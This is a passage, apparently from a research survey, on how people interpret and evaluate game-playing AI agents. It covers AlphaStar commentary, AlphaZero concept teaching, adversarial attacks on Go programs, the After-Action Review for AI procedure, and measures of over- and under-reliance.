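Players had long believed that a base should have 16 workers mining minerals. The game displays 16 as the target and turns the number red when a player exceeds it. AlphaStar usually had more than 20, and in one game against TLO it had 27.

The commentators' opinion of AlphaStar's extra workers changed over the ten games. At first they explained that workers beyond the sixteenth add very little income. Later in the same game, they noticed that AlphaStar's income was about 1,800 to TLO's 1,550. During the matches against MaNa, they observed that the extra workers made up for those the enemy killed. In the exhibition match, MaNa himself had 21 workers on minerals, and Artosis wondered whether "maybe all of us have been undermaking probes" (a probe is a Protoss worker).

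Artosis then made the question part of his review and kept checking both players' income. AlphaStar's was higher in every game. He also suggested that a raid that killed five workers would hardly matter, and that the spare workers could move to a new base as soon as it was ready.

Higher income does not prove that the extra workers were a good investment, since the money spent on them could have bought soldiers. AlphaStar's victories don't prove it either. DeepMind attributes them to better decisions, but it also clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's, so strong fighting could have made up for a mediocre economy. MaNa's win with 21 workers is just as hard to interpret because he was playing a different version of AlphaStar.

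The best independent support for putting more workers than usual on a base comes from DeepMind's account of the training. Agents in its training league gave up risky early attacks and found other strategies, including this one, so it did well against other agents. It may not work as well for human players, because they can't control their units as precisely.

### One pylon, two verdicts

In the fifth game against MaNa, AlphaStar tried to take one of his gas deposits. When he blocked the attempt, it built a pylon, a cheap support structure, inside his base. MaNa remembered laughing. Artosis at first called the pylon "about as worthless as anything could ever be".

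After about eight minutes of analysis, Artosis changed his mind. He thought the pylon had kept MaNa's soldiers busy when they might otherwise have found a building AlphaStar was using to heal its units near the front. He called the pylon a "worthwhile sacrifice".

MaNa, by contrast, thought less of AlphaStar's play when he reviewed it. He recalled that, at 4–0 down, he had assumed AlphaStar must have a master plan. Watching the game again, he said that its play had made no sense to him, one of its units had been very lucky and he should have won. Penney and colleagues describe him as crediting AlphaStar with the plan, but he seems to have been describing what he had believed during the game. If so, his four losses had led him to trust a strange decision in the fifth game too much.

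The two verdicts are compatible, because Artosis was asking whether the pylon helped and MaNa was asking whether AlphaStar had known what it was doing. A pylon built for no good reason can still distract an army. Replaying the position without the pylon would test Artosis's claim. AlphaStar's predictions, which neither man had access to, would help answer MaNa's question.

Some odd behaviour was much easier to judge. In one game, MaNa used a single transport ship to make AlphaStar march its entire army back and forth across the map several times. Artosis said AlphaStar had "no idea what to do here". Experts can be confident about a case like this because AlphaStar repeated the response and visibly gained nothing from it.

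### Several agents under one name

MaNa was baffled when AlphaStar built a wall in their third game, because he had not seen one in the first two. "I don't see any tendencies," he said. He was looking for the habits of a single player, but DeepMind had used a different agent from its league in each game. The agents had different training goals, which might be to beat a particular rival or to win with more of a certain unit.

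Anything MaNa learned about one agent could therefore mislead him about the next. A habit that appeared in most games, such as making extra workers, was probably common to the whole group, but a wall built in one game is little evidence about any of the agents. An explanation interface should always show which network is playing, and reviewers should keep separate records for each network.

The version that DeepMind announced in October 2019 was easier to study in this respect because it used one network for each race. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, but professionals still disagreed about its style. In quotations DeepMind published with the announcement, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its play made him question how much of the game professionals had really explored, while MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

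### Reasons the agent never had

An expert who finds a good reason for a strange move may have invented that reason. Penney and colleagues call this danger rationalisation, in which the expert explains why anyone might make the move instead of why this agent made it. Artosis saw the risk when he could not explain why some of AlphaStar's soldiers kept walking forward and turning back, and he remarked that "you don't want to just rationalize everything".

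Expert players are especially good at finding reasons, so being able to think of one is weak evidence that the agent had it. It is more useful to ask what else should be true if the reason is right. The extra workers provide an example:

| Proposed reason | What should follow | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| More income | AlphaStar earns more than its opponent | It did in every game Artosis reviewed |
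| Protection against raids | It makes fewer extra workers when a raid is unlikely | Not tested |
| A head start for the next base | Workers move as soon as that base is ready | Not tested; commentators found AlphaStar slow to build a second base |

Even the first row shows only an effect of the extra workers. AlphaStar might have produced them because doing so had helped it win in training, without predicting income in that particular game.

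The agent's own predictions are better evidence than an explanation the expert made up. If a search tree shows enemy flyers arriving and killing five workers, the agent at least took a raid into account. AlphaStar offered less. DeepMind's visualisation of one game against MaNa shows the agent's predicted outcome and some of the actions it considered. Such a display could show whether the agent's estimate of its chances rose or fell when it built a pylon, but not why it built the pylon.

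### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If an agent knows something that experts don't, the experts may be able to learn it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess without studying human games.

Human concepts describe part of what chess programs learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many of these concepts could be read from the program's internal activity. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, of about grandmaster strength, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. An explanation that uses only familiar chess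 terms may therefore leave out some of what determines the move.

Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, a little apart in strength, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. A concept, for them, is a direction in the network's internal activity that is stronger along the chosen line. They found it by solving

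minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers inside the network at step t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a worse line, and v is the vector representing the concept. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of those entries at zero. For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

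Many of the resulting concepts were already known to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice:

1. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. They kept a concept only if this teaching worked. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

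Only about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The researchers turned some of these into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, but didn't tell them what the concepts were. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
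|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a move that looked pointless but had a reason. The grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. A few moves later in the predicted line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. A reviewer could not have guessed this from the first bishop move, but could check it by playing through the line and then testing it with the pawn back on h7.

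All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply one of at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than it appears. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. They call the study a proof of concept.

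The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched what AlphaZero would play. The grandmasters may have become better at predicting AlphaZero, which would help a reviewer, but nobody tested whether they could tell its good ideas from its mistakes.

Schut and colleagues suggest two reasons why AlphaZero plays differently from people. It puts less weight on keeping valuable pieces, and it looks for the best move without trying to exploit a tired or hurried opponent. After his defeat, MaNa similarly said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing human errors. Some conventions that work well against people may therefore be poor advice against a machine.

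### Superhuman programs that miss the obvious

Go provides the strongest argument against always deferring to the better player. In the games against the attackers described earlier, a spectator who saw the threat that KataGo missed would have been right to object to its moves, despite being a far weaker player.

According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without any adjustment, and human experts could carry it out without a computer's help.

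Tseng and colleagues show how difficult this weakness is to remove. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, and the improved program defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers still beat it. One won 91% of its games against a version from December 2023. Another won 56% against a version from May 2024, even though KataGo was searching far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play. The researchers then trained a program through nine rounds against successive attackers. It learned to beat those it had met, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of its games. Using a different type of neural network did not solve the problem either. Later versions may be more robust, but they would need to be tested against newly trained attackers.

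An agent's predictions can show that an expert has misunderstood its reasons for a move, but they don't show that the move is good. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the losing program still predicts victory with high confidence many moves after its position has become hopeless. This mistaken estimate explains why the program doesn't defend.

### What to do about an odd move

None of these studies tested a procedure for handling odd moves, such as an agent charging up a ramp, but their mistakes and successes suggest one.

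1. Write down what you expect before watching the result. "A sentry will split this army" is specific enough to be wrong. Add what you would have done and what the agent could see. Otherwise a win will make the charge look clever and a loss will make it look stupid.

2. Look at what the agent predicted. If it foresaw a sentry and still preferred to charge, the disagreement is about whether the risk was worth taking. If it predicted an empty ramp despite having just seen a sentry there, you have probably found a fault. When the agent gives only a chance of winning, check whether the number falls once the trap closes. If it stays high while the army dies, stop relying on the agent's estimates in that kind of position.

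3. Compare results over many games with the same version of the agent. Agents may charge mostly when they are already ahead, so the fairest test starts from the same saved positions and lets the agent charge in half the games and wait in the other half. If it wins about half its games, ten tries of each kind give a difference with a standard error of 22 percentage points. It takes about 200 of each to bring that down to five points. Include opponents who know about the habit and prepare for it.

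4. If you can't collect enough games, record the move as undecided, along with the evidence that would settle it. Until someone obtains that evidence, keep control near ramps in any game you can't afford to lose.

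## Reviewing an agent step by step after a game

A reviewer who has a replay, a search tree and a list of suspicious moments still has to decide how to use them. One person might read the whole tree before watching anything, while another looks only at the agent's top-rated option and stops at the first odd purchase. Dodge and colleagues came to think that this tired participants in their study of search trees, because they had to invent a way of working while trying to form a mental model of the agent. Frandzel (2022), in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, reports that success varied widely when reviewers chose their own approach. The article quotes Alan Fern, who led the Oregon State project, as saying that good tools are "only part of the story".

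The group's answer was After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a fixed sequence of questions that a reviewer answers about each decision.

### From army debriefings to game agents

The US Army devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader collects data during the exercise, then gathers the group, restates the objectives and asks open questions about what happened. The group agrees on an account, discusses where its performance fell short and plans what to do differently. Hospitals, transport services and fire crews have adapted the method. Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis of 61 studies, all of people reviewing human performance, found a moderate benefit overall.

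Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the method for AI agents. They chose it because it has a logical order, is well established and works during a task as well as at the end. They started from a medical version whose steps spell DEBRIEF: define the rules, explain the goals, benchmark the performance, review the plan, identify what happened, examine why and formalise the learning. The AI version leaves out the benchmark and formalises the learning for each decision and again at the end.

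In an Army review, the people who made the decisions can say what they were thinking. An agent can't do this, so the reviewer needs an explanation of its reasoning. Soldiers review an exercise to improve as a team, while the person reviewing an agent wants to know whether to rely on it.

The seven steps are:

1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
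3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the replay and describes what did happen.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, first from the replay alone and then with the agent's explanation.
6. The reviewer proposes a change and says whether they would let the agent make this kind of decision for them.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer draws conclusions from all of them.

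The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. In an invented example from Tug-of-War, the agent's top base is down to 40% of its health, and the enemy has three buildings producing marines in the top lane. The agent has 225 minerals, enough for three baneling buildings.

| Step | Question | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What should happen next? | It should build banelings at the top, because they beat marines. |
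| 4 | What happened? | It built one immortal building at the bottom. The marines cut the top base to 25%. |
| 5 | Why, judging by the replay? | It may be trying to win at the bottom before the top falls. |
| 5 | Why, judging by the search tree? | It predicted that the top base would be back at full health next round. Bases can't heal. |
| 6 | What would you change? | It should defend a damaged base. |
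| 6 | Would you let it make this kind of decision for you? | Not when one of its bases is damaged. |

The first reason was plausible, but the search tree didn't support it. If the reviewer had stopped there, they would have credited the agent with a bold strategy. Instead, they looked at the tree and asked again, and found a fault and a situation in which to keep control. In step 7, they would check whether the other decisions fit that conclusion.

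### What each step is for

Dodge and colleagues ask people for a prediction first so that they second-guess the agent rather than passively accept what it does. They draw on learning research that found that students who explain examples to themselves do better than those who mostly rely on the examples.

Mai and colleagues worded this question as what "should" happen, while Khanna and colleagues later asked what the agent would do. The two wordings can get different answers. A reviewer who has already seen the agent neglect a damaged base might want it to choose banelings but expect it to choose an immortal. Asking both questions is useful because the first compares the agent with the reviewer's own standards and the second tests the reviewer's mental model of the agent.

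Describing what happened makes the reviewer establish the facts before judging them. This can be difficult even in a simple game. One participant in the second study by Dodge and colleagues wrote, "I'm unable to notice all possible changes at a decision point."

A reviewer who objects to one of the agent's actions can propose a different one and look it up in the tree. In the example, they could look for buying banelings at the top and see how the agent valued it, unless the agent had pruned that option.

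The researchers in the first study also gave participants index cards for noting anything good, bad or interesting. They borrowed this format from commentators who had analysed AlphaStar. The cards save reviewers from relying on memory, and Dodge and colleagues suggest that the cards could also help to compare several people's assessments of the same agent. One participant liked being able to look back at the agent's mistakes, while another felt they could remember them without cards.

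Khanna and colleagues added labels, short names that reviewers can give to the problems they find. In the example, the reviewer might write "base heals" and reuse that label whenever the error reappears. Pilot sessions had suggested that the procedure made people search more consistently, and the researchers hoped labels would strengthen this effect.

### What the first studies found

In the first study, 11 students each reviewed a game of 22 decisions with a researcher. They stopped at every third decision and at the last one, and spent up to seven minutes on each of these decisions. The researchers recruited people familiar with real-time strategy games, but only 46% had played them for ten hours or more.

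Many of the students said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. Only one said the procedure didn't help, because they felt they already understood the agent from their experience of similar games. Some found it repetitive.

The researchers also rated the students' remarks on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to describe levels of learning. All 11 students reached the fifth of its six levels at least once, meaning they took a position and justified it. This is weak evidence that the procedure works, because Step 6 asks people to take a position, the study had no comparison group, and a well-argued judgment can be wrong. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the study provides little evidence about whether the students' mental models were accurate.

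A count of the topics each question prompted people to discuss is more useful for designers. The researchers sorted the answers using Lim and Dey's question types, which include a system's inputs (the information it had), its internal model and its outputs. They applied 750 labels in all.

| Question | Labels | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen? | 122 | What Could Happen 58%, Inputs 20% |
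| What happened? | 186 | Outputs 40%, Inputs 28% |
| Why did the rounds go as they did? | 131 | Why Did 24%, Model 24%, Outputs 23% |
| Why did the agent do what it did? (with the explanation) | 197 | Inputs 30%, Why Did 28%, Outputs 18% |
| What would you change? | 114 | How To 49%, Inputs 33% |

Mai and colleagues see this variety as a strength because each question led people to think about the agent in a different way. The wording of the questions partly explains the result, since people who are asked why something happened naturally talk about reasons. But getting people to talk about reasons may be all a procedure needs to do, as the pairs who watched StarCraft without a procedure seldom asked for them.

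The two researchers who labeled the answers agreed on 76% of the labels in their shared sample, a little below the 80% they regard as good. The table leaves out the question about letting the agent decide, which may be why only ten of the 750 labels were for Judgment.

A second study, which compared search trees with values alone, used a similar procedure in both groups. It shortened step 6 to the question about changes, so participants did not have to say after each decision whether they would rely on the agent.

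### Testing the procedure against a free search

The first two studies had no group that worked without the procedure. Khanna and colleagues included one in an experiment published in 2022. They recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. About a third were not students, and the median age was 24. The researchers tossed coins to assign 33 people to work with the procedure and 32 to work without it.

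All participants joined a two-hour video session, took a 30-to-40-minute tutorial and watched the same Tug-of-War game, which the agent lost. The replay paused at two decisions. At each one, participants predicted the agent's purchase, watched it and then had 10 to 40 minutes to search the agent's tree for problems. Both groups saw the same tree, with five of the agent's possible purchases laid out in rows.

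The researchers knew of ten faults in these trees, five at each decision. In one, the agent predicted it would have 21 marines in a lane where it had only four marine buildings.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's move | Predict it | Predict it |
| After the move | Say what the agent did, why, and what to change | Say what the agent did |
| For each problem | Mark the place, say what is wrong, why, and what to change; add a label if wanted | Mark the place and describe the problem |
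| Order of work | Finish one row before starting another | Move freely |

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place and up to one for describing the problem. People who reported the same fault several times got credit for it only once. If S is a person's total score and R is the number of problems they reported, then

recall = S / 20

precision = S / 2R

Recall is the share of the available points that the person earned. Precision shows how much a typical report contributed. Suppose someone files 13 reports, fully identifies two faults and marks the place of a third without describing it. They score 5 points, so their recall is 0.25 and their precision is 0.19. This is close to the average for people who used the procedure:

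| Average | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The differences in reports and recall are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for both). The difference in precision is much less certain (p = 0.046), and it was not significant when the researchers analysed prediction errors and valuation errors separately. If people had started calling everything a problem, precision would have fallen, but it did not. For each of the ten faults, more people found it in the group with the procedure than in the group without.

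### How large was the benefit?

Khanna and colleagues write that people who used the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but their figure, 5.889, is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. Suppose 40 in 100 people who use the procedure find a fault, and 10 in 100 who don't use it find the same fault. The users are four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is (40/60) / (10/90), or 6. The benefit looks smaller in average recall, which rose about threefold, from 1.6 to 4.7 points out of 20.

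This is a large improvement from only a set of questions and a few rules, but people who used the procedure still missed more than three quarters of the available points. A developer who relied on one reviewer would miss most of the faults, even after telling the reviewer which two decisions to study. The researchers think two hours was too short.

Precision was also low. On average, a report earned less than a fifth of the possible points, so most reports were repeats, partial finds or complaints about something other than the ten known faults. Some of those complaints may have been justified. The researchers told people, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," but scored only the faults they had chosen in advance. People in the group with the procedure also used 70 labels to say that a marked place was not a problem after all. If those labels counted as reports, they raised the group's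 total and lowered its precision.

Recall varied more between people with the procedure than without it (a standard deviation of 0.160, against 0.105). Frandzel describes the results with the procedure as more consistent, but this is true only relative to average recall, which rose proportionally more. Some people still found almost nothing, so a developer should use several reviewers.

### What the experiment leaves open

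The faults were easier to notice than an agent's usual faults because the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten after pilot participants rarely found the subtle ones. The tenth, in which purchases in one lane affected the other lane, needed no exaggeration. Going by the article's numbering, it was also the only fault that nobody found without the procedure.

The researchers had also pruned the tree so that everyone saw the parts with faults. Someone reviewing a new agent has to find those parts first. Tools such as Tabatabai and colleagues' timeline may help, but the experiment did not test the procedure with such tools.

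The participants all knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. None of them reviewed a decision without known faults, so the experiment can't show whether the procedure makes people too suspicious of an agent that plays well. It also didn't measure whether people made better decisions about when to let the agent play, only whether they found faults.

People who used the procedure spent significantly longer on both decisions. The extra time may be worthwhile, but it alone might have helped them find more, so a fair test would give both groups the same amount. The procedure's users did not report significantly more mental effort or time pressure, but 14 of the 65 people did not finish the questionnaire that measured these.

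The design also doesn't show which steps helped. Both groups predicted the agent's move and described it afterwards, so those steps can't explain the difference between them. The difference must come from the questions about reasons and changes, the labels, the rule about finishing a row, the extra time, or some combination. The row rule may have mattered a lot. Everyone who had to work through the ten rows one at a time filed at least nine reports, while three quarters of the other group filed eight or fewer. If the rule accounts for most of the benefit, an interface could provide it with fewer questions.

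### What people wrote on the labels

Participants could write any label they liked. The most common kinds used ideas from the game, such as "suddenly immortals", or ideas about the AI, such as "bad prediction", with more than 120 of each. Others were numbers or places ("first row"), and one person wrote "bored".

People who used labels about the AI, the game or arithmetic tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. The other kinds of label had small negative correlations with success. Khanna and colleagues suggest that naming a problem may help people explain it to themselves and recognise it elsewhere. Success could also lead to labelling, since people who had understood a fault were better able to name it, and those who found more faults had more to label. Settling this would require some people to use the procedure without labels.

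Whatever the answer, descriptive labels can also help developers find the same error in other games. One participant wrote "Nexus health" on a report that a base's health was low in one state and full in the next. A developer who sees this label can write a script to search for other cases, as Lam and colleagues did. A developer can't tell what to search for from a label such as "problem2".

### Later versions

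In 2022, Frandzel reported that the Oregon State researchers were looking for partners to test the procedure further. The later work described here extends the idea but does not repeat the comparison.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an After-Action Explanation for people who play alongside an agent. In the paper's version of Minecraft, a person and an agent build a house together, and the person then reviews the session. The screen shows both players' views side by side, and the timeline marks where the agent made decisions. The person can also question GPT-4, which receives a log of events, a description of the agent and the current time in the video, but not the video itself.

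Suppose the agent keeps chopping wood after the person has collected enough for the whole house. The person can ask which part of its decision tree the agent was following, and GPT-4 can base its reply on the log, which records this. Gu and colleagues also describe a second agent that runs on a language model. For that agent, the system saves conversations and commands, which are less direct evidence of why it acted.

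Users can easily ask questions in the chat, but they have to think of the questions themselves. The tool has no step in which they predict the agent's behaviour or commit to their own explanation before asking for one. They therefore have to do some of the work that the Oregon State procedure did for them. Gu and colleagues planned an experiment in which people would build three houses, with or without the tool between attempts, while the agent made random errors in perception, decisions or actions, but they report no results. These three kinds of error come from military debriefings and would make good prompts for step 5, because an agent that never saw an army needs a different remedy from one that saw it and chose badly.

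Some evidence suggests that reviews help teams of people and robots. In the search-mission experiment by Dallas and colleagues, all three groups performed better after a review. But because every group had a review, practice could explain the improvement. The experimenter also told people what they should have done, whereas in After-Action Review for AI people have to work it out themselves.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a stricter test of explanations. A language model that writes code would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and try to repair the agent. The score would be

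(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is the agent's performance in that condition. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the repaired one 60 and a healthy one 100, the score is 0.5. A repair shows that the diagnosis was useful, whereas people in the 2022 experiment got credit for pointing out an error whether or not it had affected the agent's play.

The proposal has no results yet. Even if an explanation helps a language model fix code, it may not help a player decide when to take over. Rachum and colleagues expect that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They also warn that the evidence for repeated questioning is mixed. In one study they cite, people who could change an agent's inputs and watch the effect often didn't know where to start. This supports giving reviewers a first question, as the Oregon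 State procedure does.

### Signs that a review is going wrong

A reviewer can answer every question and still learn little about the agent. One sign of this is that the answers would be the same without the explanation. In the second study by Dodge and colleagues, only 50 of 132 answers clearly used the explanation. Reviewers can answer some questions without it, but they need it to give their reason in step 5. If that reason mentions nothing from the tree, the facilitator should ask which prediction supports it.

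Another warning sign is that a reviewer's complaints are all about what the agent bought. "It should have bought banelings" describes a failure, but the reviewer still has to look for the fault that caused it. Reviewers can also read too much into an explanation. Students in the first study, for example, saw a long-term plan in a tree that covered only two rounds. A reviewer who sees a plan should be able to point to where the explanation shows it.

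Several reports may describe the same fault, so a growing number of reports does not always mean progress. Sorting them by label will show the repeats. Labels can also show that reviewers have had enough. For example, six labels in the 2022 experiment were comments that time had run out. It is better to review fewer decisions properly, or to let reviewers choose where to pause, as Dodge and colleagues suggest.

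The most serious sign is a final verdict with no conditions, such as "It's a good player", because nobody can use it to decide when to take over. The facilitator should go back to a decision the reviewer disliked and ask what other situations would worry them for the same reason. If they disliked none of the decisions, the reviewer should look at some from a game the agent lost.

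## Measuring whether trust matches the agent's ability

A useful review ends with a verdict such as "I'd let it play, except when one of its bases is damaged." To check the verdict, a researcher has to compare it with how the agent plays in those situations. Few studies of game-playing agents have done this. Most measured something easier, which can improve even while the reviewer's decisions get worse.

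### Four kinds of measurement

| Measure | What the reviewer does | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Rates the agent, often from 1 to 5 | A single rating doesn't show whether the reviewer knows when the agent fails |
| Prediction | Says what the agent will do next | Someone can predict a bad move without recognising that it is bad |
| Ranking | Puts several agents in order of skill | Even the best agent may handle some situations badly |
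| Delegation | Lets the agent play or keeps control, situation by situation | People also delegate because they are busy or curious |

Much of the existing evidence is about people's mental models of the agent rather than their reliance on it. The 4-Towers predictions, the CausalXRL ratings, and the recall and precision scores in the fault-finding experiment don't measure whether people choose to let the agent play.

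Only delegation measures reliance directly. Stated trust becomes much more informative, though, if reviewers express it as a probability for each situation. A researcher can then calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated chance that the agent will play well, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent plays well in 70% of situations. A reviewer who says "70%" every time is right on average and scores 0.21. Another reviewer, who says 90% for every situation the agent handles well and 30% for the rest, scores 0.034 and, unlike the first, knows when to take over.

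Asking people which agent they would rather play with measures preference, which can depend on more than the agent's ability. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared five agents that adapted to their human partners in different ways. People preferred agents that took the human's actions into account to agents that only maximised performance, apparently in part because they wanted to contribute to the team. Similarly, a StarCraft player who trusts an agent may still keep control of the army because fighting is fun.

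### Counting both kinds of mistake

Each choice to delegate falls into one of four groups:

| | Reviewer delegates | Reviewer keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would play well | A | B |
| Agent would play badly | C | D |

The two error rates are

over-reliance = C / (C + D)

under-reliance = B / (A + B)

Over-reliance is the share of the bad situations that the reviewer hands over to the agent, and under-reliance is the share of the good situations that the reviewer keeps.

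In a hypothetical example, an agent plays well in 14 of 20 situations. One reviewer decides whether to delegate each situation to the agent without seeing explanations, and a similar reviewer does the same with explanations. A bad delegation counts three times as much as a missed good one, so each reviewer's total penalty is 3C + B, where C is the number of bad delegations and B is the number of missed good ones.

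| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good situations delegated (of 14) | 11 | 13 |
| Bad situations delegated (of 6) | 4 | 5 |
| Correct choices (of 20) | 13 | 14 |
| Under-reliance | 21% | 7% |
| Over-reliance | 67% | 83% |
| Total cost | 15 | 16 |

The explanations mainly made the reviewer more willing to delegate, from 15 situations to 18. The reviewer did not get noticeably better at telling good situations from bad ones, since the gap between the delegation rates in the two kinds was 12 percentage points without explanations and 10 with them. Counting only correct choices would hide this and make the explanations look helpful.

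Whether the explanations helped depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a bad delegation does w times as much harm as a missed good one, the total harm is 4w + 3 without explanations and 5w + 1 with them, so the explanations help only when w is less than 2. That is the case in a friendly game where both mistakes are about equally bad, but in a tournament where one collapse ends the match, the explanations are harmful.

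Both reviewers would have done better never to delegate at all, which would have cost 14. If p is the chance that the agent will play well, delegating has an expected cost of w(1 − p) and keeping control has an expected cost of p. Delegation therefore pays only when

p > w / (w + 1)

With w = 3, the threshold for delegating is 75%. This agent plays well only 70% of the time, so a reviewer who knows nothing about the particular situation should keep control. Studies should report the expected loss from always delegating and from never delegating, because an explanation has little practical value if reviewers who use it can't do better than the better of those two policies.

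The formulas also require a definition of playing "well". For a decision about delegation, the agent should be compared with the person who would otherwise play. If the agent wins 60% of games from a saved position and the reviewer would win 80%, the reviewer should keep control. The 20-point difference is also a natural measure of how bad the wrong choice is, and it gives near-ties little weight. Estimating this difference requires playing each position many times, with the agent and with players of the reviewer's strength.

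Twenty choices are far too few for a real study. The rise in over-reliance from 67% to 83% comes from one extra delegation. With only six bad situations, a rate of 67% has a standard error of 19 percentage points. Reducing the error to five points would take about 90 independent choices in bad situations, and one person's choices are seldom independent.

### How well people rank agents

Researchers have more often asked people which agent is best. In *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) recruited 45 StarCraft players, 15 each at novice, medium and expert level, to play against 18 bots that had finished near the top of an annual competition between 2011 and 2015. Each person played six of the bots once, making 270 matches in total. After every match, the player scored the bot's overall performance and six specific qualities, such as its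 build order, its control of units and how human it seemed. At the end, each player ranked the six bots they had faced.

The researchers also ran a tournament of 9,450 matches between 15 of the bots (the other three no longer worked with the software). Five of the six bots from 2015 took the first five places, so by this measure the best bots had improved. But the human players saw little progress over the years, and their evaluations differed substantially from the competition's ranking.

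Both judgments could be right. Developers build bots to beat other bots in competitions, and some of their improvements may be useless against people. Results also varied with the choice of rival bots. IceBot, the winner of the 2014 competition, won 87% of its games against other bots from that year but only 47% against bots from other years.

Judging whether the players were right requires knowing how strong each bot was against people. The matches can't show this because the bots won too few of them. Penney and colleagues report that the humans won 88% of the matches, so the bots won about 32 in total, an average of fewer than two each.

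In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) checked people's rankings against a clearer standard, the results of games between the agents. They used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 9-by-4 board and try to get four in a row. They trained one agent, then made weaker copies by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They chose five of these "mutants" and had every pair among the six agents play 1,000 games.

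Ten people then ranked the six agents from best to worst. They came from many backgrounds, including art and finance, so this was not a study of experts. They could choose which agents to watch, and three kinds of chart showed how highly an agent scored each square. After each game, they answered questions adapted from After-Action Review for AI.

| Agent | Wins in 5,000 games | People who ranked it correctly (of 10) |
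|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 4,470 | 7 |
| 2 | 3,811 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,712 | 3 |
| 4 | 2,017 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,474 | 4 |
| 6 | 503 | 7 |

Two participants ranked every agent correctly. Across all participants, 29 of the 60 placements were correct, compared with an average of ten from guessing, and 23 of the 31 errors were off by only one place. One of the two participants with a perfect ranking noticed that the best agent misjudged its chances and "could guarantee a win earlier", but still ranked it first, which is the kind of mixed opinion a reviewer should be able to hold.

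Most mistakes were about the agents in the middle of the ranking. Agents 3 and 4 were nearly equal when they played each other, with 526 wins to 474, so confusing them would rarely matter much. The correct order also depended on how the agents were compared. Agent 4 beat agent 5 in 592 of their 1,000 games, but against an opponent that moved at random, agent 5 won 81% of its games and agent 4 won 73%.

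Dodge and colleagues use the term "explanation resolution", by analogy with a microscope, for the smallest difference in skill that an explanation lets people detect. Measuring it would be a good way to compare explanations, but everyone in their study had the same three charts, so the study can't show whether the charts improved anyone's ranking.

### Experts and advice

Experts may also respond differently to an agent that explains itself. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built a system that gave advice and studied how people responded to it, using an online experiment and a survey. People who knew more about the subject trusted the system less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations may be overrated for users with little expertise but vital for users with a lot.

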